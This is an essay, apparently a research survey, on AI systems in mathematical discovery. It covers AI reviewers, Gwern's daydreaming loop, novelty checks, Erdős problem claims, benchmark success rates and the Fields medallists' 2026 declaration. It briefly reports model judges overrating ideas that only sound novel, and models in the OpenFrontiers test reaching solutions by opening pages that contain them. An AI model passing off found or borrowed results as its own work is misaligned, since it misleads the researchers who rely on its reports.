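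Newer AI reviewers are better at finding specific faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a system based on GPT-5.4 reviewed 78 papers from the Nature family of journals. About 95% of its comments were correct, significant and supported by evidence, according to a model that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. But the system raised only 42% of the valid points that human reviewers had made. It is therefore useful to an author, who can fix the faults it finds, but weaker as an acceptance test, because a paper can pass with a flaw it misses.

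*AppliedScientist* (2026), which revises papers repeatedly in response to AI reviews, warns that a stronger writing model doesn't help if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. One way to limit this problem is to score different qualities separately. In *Stateful Discovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) have a language model give two scores to each claim that a system draws from a dataset, one for how well the analysis supports it and one for how much it adds to a simple first look at the data. A claim must score at least 4 out of 5 on both. The support score is easier to trust because the judge can compare the claim with the output of the analysis, while the score for added value is still a matter of taste.

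### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a loop that runs without a particular problem to solve. He asks why language models had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough despite knowing so much, a question the proofs of 2026 have since made outdated. He suggests that people make unexpected connections because their minds keep working in the background, while a model only responds to prompts.

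Gwern's remedy is to pick two concepts at random from a large store and ask a model for a deep, non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis. A second prompt asks a model to act as a critic and rate the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go into the store, where they can combine with everything else. A store of 10,000 concepts has about 50 million pairs, and each new entry adds another 10,000, so the loop would not run out of material, though nearly all the pairs would be useless. Gwern roughly estimates that the loop would cost at most 20 times as much as ordinary use. He thinks only researchers and other heavy users, or AI companies that want new training data, would pay that much.

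The proposal relies on judging being easier than inventing. Gwern's example is that it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one, since a reader gets a pun at once. The assumption is much less true of research ideas, where experts who read a careful research proposal of about a thousand words agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

Even an accurate critic would also accept far more bad ideas than good ones if good ones are rare. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, and the critic wrongly accepts only 1% of the rest. Out of 50 million pairs, it would accept at most 50 good ideas and about 500,000 bad ones. Accepted ideas become material for new pairs, so the store would soon consist mostly of the critic's mistakes. Gwern himself calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether the results need outside review before they enter the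 store.

Studies of model judges suggest that these mistakes would be systematic. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites a test on 1,381 ideas in which models' judgments of novelty could differ substantially from experts', even when the models' reasons sounded human. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes another test in which model judges overrated ideas that sounded novel but later had no impact. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest for novelty would collect ideas of this kind.

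A stricter critic would help, but it would need more than the wording of an idea to judge by. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) partly achieves this. Its system looks for coherent research directions that researchers are unlikely to think of. An automated pipeline then tries each idea in a small experiment and writes up the result, and a language model compares the write-ups in pairs. The final judge is still a model, but it has some experimental results to go on, and the paper checks its verdicts against those of 50 experts.

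## Whether the accepted outputs are new

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued that language models had "never done anything important". Despite their vast knowledge, he wrote, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and contributed no new insight to any science. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thought this might be wrong and asked other readers for counterexamples.

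Demski's own example was a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had read it somewhere, but the chemist found no mention of it, even knowing what to look for. Another reader named an AI system that had given a research team five hypotheses about a superbug, one of which the team had already confirmed but not yet published. This example became less impressive when someone found that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system.

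The best answer was FunSearch's cap set of 512 lists, which was more than a year old by then. One objection was that the model was only part of a larger system. That matters for claims about what a model can do alone, but not for generate-and-test, where the larger system is the method. Another reader had used a model to write programs that settled open cases in combinatorial design, but admitted that people could probably have settled them by trying several methods.

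In the same discussion, Wyeth accepted that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, unless the conjecture was made up for the purpose. Many proofs from 2026 meet this standard. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems in its October release, or about 234, as fully solved. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

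Wyeth's claim is therefore out of date, whether or not it was right in 2025. But he also said the real standard was "conceptual knowledge production", which is harder to judge because a proof can settle an old question without introducing a new concept.

### How people check whether a result is new

The usual check is to search the literature for an older paper with the same result, which would prove that the output isn't new. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of novelty. The older paper may use different terms, as with the research proposal that renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix", or it may state a more general theorem that nobody has connected with the question.

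Sometimes the training data contain everything needed for an answer, but no single source states it. Demski mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and several named ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris. The new training texts together implied this answer, though none of them stated it. The chemist's fix may have been a similar inference from many pieces of ordinary chemistry. If so, it would be new to the literature but not very surprising to an expert.

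Another check uses the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test involving gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by repeated steps downhill. A recent paper asked how large the steps can be if no step may bring a bigger improvement than the one before. The answer is a multiple of 1/L, where L is a limit on how quickly the function's slope can change. The paper's first version proved that steps up to 1/L are safe and that steps above 1.75/L are not. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L are safe.

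Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result. It proved in less than 18 minutes that steps up to 1.5/L are safe, which closes two thirds of the gap. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck found no web search in the model's record of its reasoning. The model's proof was also quite different from the one in the second version. That difference is probably the best evidence that the model didn't copy, since outsiders can't check a cutoff date and a record of reasoning may be incomplete. The result was modest, and Bubeck thinks some experts could have proved it within hours.

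Cutoff dates don't help if the model can search the web. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven models 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026. Each model had to write a proof in Lean. The models solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 without access to the literature, and up to 27 with the live web. In 167 of the 181 successes with web access, the model had opened a page containing the solution. On Erdős problem 152, all 28 attempts without the live web failed, and 11 of 14 with it succeeded. In each of those 11, the model had first opened the problem's web page or a forum thread that links to the proof.

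A model may also have been trained on solutions found by earlier models from the same company. Yao and colleagues therefore report separate scores that exclude problems those models solved. For one OpenAI model, this reduced the list from 40 problems to 15.

The right expert, reading carefully, can recognise a known argument even when its wording and setting have changed. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together 30 reviewers in October to grade anonymous solutions to ten problems. They judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 from ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model. When a proof doesn't cite the work it draws on, readers can easily mistake borrowed ideas for new ones.

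### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

The Erdős Problems website shows how common this mistake can be. Its "open" label means that neither Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, nor its other users know of a solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

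In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted it. According to the same article, Bloom called the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 "big news". His assessment of the later results is more credible because he had publicly rejected the earlier claim.

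Google DeepMind's *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini* (2026) covers about 700 Erdős problems labeled "open". The researchers addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, while the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *LeanMarathon* cites the same work but says that the system solved four problems autonomously, so the count may depend on the definition of "autonomously".

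Because so many solutions are already in print, a search that finds no earlier version of a solution still leaves considerable doubt about whether it is new. Suppose 60% of the solutions to such problems are in print and a careful search finds 80% of those. Out of 100 solutions, the search identifies 48 as old. Of the 52 that seem new, 12 are in print, so a solution that seems new still has a 23% chance of being old.

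A search that finds no earlier solution is much stronger evidence of novelty when the problem is famous. Erdős problem 1, which GPT-6 Astra disproved, dates from 1931, and specialists would almost certainly have heard of an earlier disproof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the possibility of an overlooked solution is hardly worth considering.

In their survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues stress the difference between contributions that involve existing literature and other progress on Erdős problems. It helps to divide the cases further:

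| What happened | New to the literature? | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a published solution | No | A search |
| The model wrote a proof, and people later found an older one | No | A proof, perhaps an independent one |
| The model extended a published argument to the open case | Partly | The missing steps |
| The model wrote a proof, and nobody has found an older one | Apparently | A proof |

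Cases can move from the last row to the second when somebody finds an old paper, but they hardly ever move back, so a count of apparently new solutions tends to shrink over time. The second row is the hardest to interpret because the model may have worked out the proof independently, or it may have reproduced the argument from the old paper in its training data without citing it.

### Old ideas in new places

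AlphaEvolve produced a Kakeya set in four dimensions that nearly matched a construction already in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues had not given it that construction, but the training data of the Gemini models that wrote the programs may have included it. Overall, the researchers judged in 2025 that the method finds things already within reach of known ideas.

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI still took a similar view of AI mathematics as a whole. It wrote in *About FrontierMath* that even the most impressive AI contributions had so far consisted of applying known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step for a model. The results of the following months are a good test of that view because many of them surprised specialists.

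One of the October results concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zeros lie in the outer eighth on either side. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

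Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", followed by a question mark, on the originality of the October proof. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. The methods may have been mostly known, but experts didn't expect them to be enough.

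Another October proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They tried to extend that result to fractions by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain type of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula. It depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would also affect this one.

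Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first impressions of the release. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in two of the solutions. It replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. Sauer had used the trick in several unexpected contexts himself, but these two problems were very far apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The novelty was in applying an existing trick to these problems. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction".

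Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 results. But he wrote this three days after the release, when no one could have read all the papers, and he was describing what mathematicians could do if and when they understood them. Sauer's and Calegari's comments are more informative because each concerns a particular argument in the commenter's own field.

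These results don't refute what Georgiev and colleagues said about AlphaEvolve, because they came from much stronger models, mostly without an evolutionary search. The phrase "within reach of known ideas" is also rather loose, because it is easy to find precedents for the parts of a proof once it exists. This is true of most human proofs as well. A stricter test is whether experts expected the result, since they can answer that before they see the proof. By that standard, several of the 2026 proofs were non-obvious, even if they consist largely of known tools. It will take longer to find out whether any of them contains a new theory.

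### What the announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote this and list other gaps he named, including costs, the amount of human help and overlap with earlier literature.

A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that at most 1% to 5% of the attempts behind OpenAI's August results had succeeded. The October release reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. Even a benchmark can stop showing its failed attempts. Epoch AI, which maintains a list of open problems for testing AI, removed them from its website in June 2026.

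Human help can be decisive without being obvious. Alex Lupsasca, one of Bubeck's co-authors, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He then asked it the easier version of the question, for empty space. After it solved that, he repeated the original question and got the right answer. Lupsasca could tell that the first answer was wrong and which easier question might help because he already knew the symmetries from his own work, an advantage nobody has on an open problem.

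It can be impossible to separate the human contribution from the model's. Huang and colleagues solved a problem about whether a particular group of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23, can arise from an equation with rational coefficients. One of them said that it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. In August, Epoch AI therefore classed the problem as solved by humans. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when a study has only human and AI categories, so the same kind of solution could be classed as human in August and as AI in September.

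In a generate-and-test loop, the people who run the model choose the problem and write the test, so it would be fairer to credit results like AlphaEvolve's to the model, the test and the people together than to the model alone.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how its model reached the October results. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The company also says the zeta function proof didn't come from its standard procedure, so readers can't tell whether it took one very long run or thousands of candidates and a strict test.

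### Success rates on fixed lists of problems

Measuring a success rate requires fixing the list of problems before the attempts begin. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, suggests measuring AI's effect on mathematics by how fast problems on existing lists get solved, though it calls this a crude metric.

Two collections of open problems use the same kind of acceptance test as AlphaEvolve: a program checks each answer, and it can do so even if nobody has found one before. HorizonMath has 101 problems that ask for exact formulas, better solutions to optimisation problems, or objects that may or may not exist. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50. One of these was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly check all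 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counts it as solved by AI.

According to the comment on Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August, mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution, because a problem may ask for an object that a program could check but that doesn't exist. If that is right, AI systems had solved 7% to 10% of the solvable problems.

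Epoch AI has also removed problems from its list after AI solved them. Readers of Demski's post later cited an AI solution to a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, as an example of a discovery by a language model. The problem was on the list at the time, but Epoch AI removed it in July because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. It had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution in March for a similar reason. Both decisions may be correct, but problems tend to look easier once they are solved, and removing them lowers the score.

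The table compares four tests:

| Test | Problems | Best result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 unsolved | 3 solved by August 2026 | Attempts by anyone |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved | 2 solved, by GPT-6 Astra | One attempt each, up to $300 |
| OpenFrontiers | 40 solved during 2026 | 7 solved, by GPT-6.1 Sol | One attempt each, 3 hours, no web |
| First Proof, October 2026 | 10 with known short solutions | 9 solved, by ProofCouncil | 24 hours, $1,888 in total |

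The rates range from 3% to 90%, mainly because the lists differ in difficulty. First Proof chose problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, while Bloom chose the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems. No single rate describes what AI can do in mathematics, but repeating the same test with new models can show progress. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra each solved two more problems in First Proof's October test than in the previous one. Astra by itself solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36.

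Scores in OpenFrontiers were low partly because the models stopped early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes, although they had three hours. When the researchers kept telling them to continue, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 2 to 7 and Claude's from 0 to 4. The strongest models weren't included. Without the live web, 44 of the 53 successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions.

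OpenFrontiers also records who solved each problem. Of 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, 55 have solutions whose key mathematics is credited to an AI system. The share was 14 of 34 in the first half of the year and 41 of 76 from July to September. These figures overstate AI's share of mathematics as a whole, because Yao and colleagues found some of the problems by searching releases of AI solutions.

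The December 2026 count by djbinder avoids that bias because it ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four. The count includes solutions that people found with heavy AI assistance, and a much-discussed problem isn't necessarily a hard one. But neither point comes close to explaining such a large increase.

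The same count gives some evidence that AI does more than search quickly. A counterexample is usually an object that a program can search for and check, so if AI were mainly a fast searcher, most of its results would probably be counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, most of the AI results are general proofs and only a fifth are counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release is also about a fifth (78 of 372).

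### Solving a problem and understanding it

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it. They accept that AI can now solve important open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, while mathematicians treat it as only a tool and a proxy for understanding.

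*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, presents the argument of 25 Fields medallists that famous problems serve as landmarks. Solving one has usually meant finding a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it, a process that can take decades. The medallists fear that companies producing true-or-false verdicts at ever greater speed will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also complain that hasty announcements leave no time to work out what is new in a proof and to credit earlier work.

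The number of famous problems solved is a score that can stop tracking quality. When only people solved these problems, a solution was good evidence of new understanding, because they could rarely solve one without it. A company that optimises the number of solutions can raise that number without adding to understanding. The comparison with a faulty acceptance test is imperfect, though, because a correct proof that nobody has understood still contains ideas that people can study later, whereas a protein that scores well but doesn't glow is useless.

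In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. Nguyen therefore sees machine-checked proofs as an addition to their tools. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will be able to use such results, but a weaker one to the worry about training students, because they learn to do research partly by working on unsolved problems.

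M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded publishing many papers, so he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand a change in what the profession rewards.

First Proof's October results offer some support for the medallists' distinction. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but reviewers found its explanations weak, and a third of its responses received negative average scores. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases.
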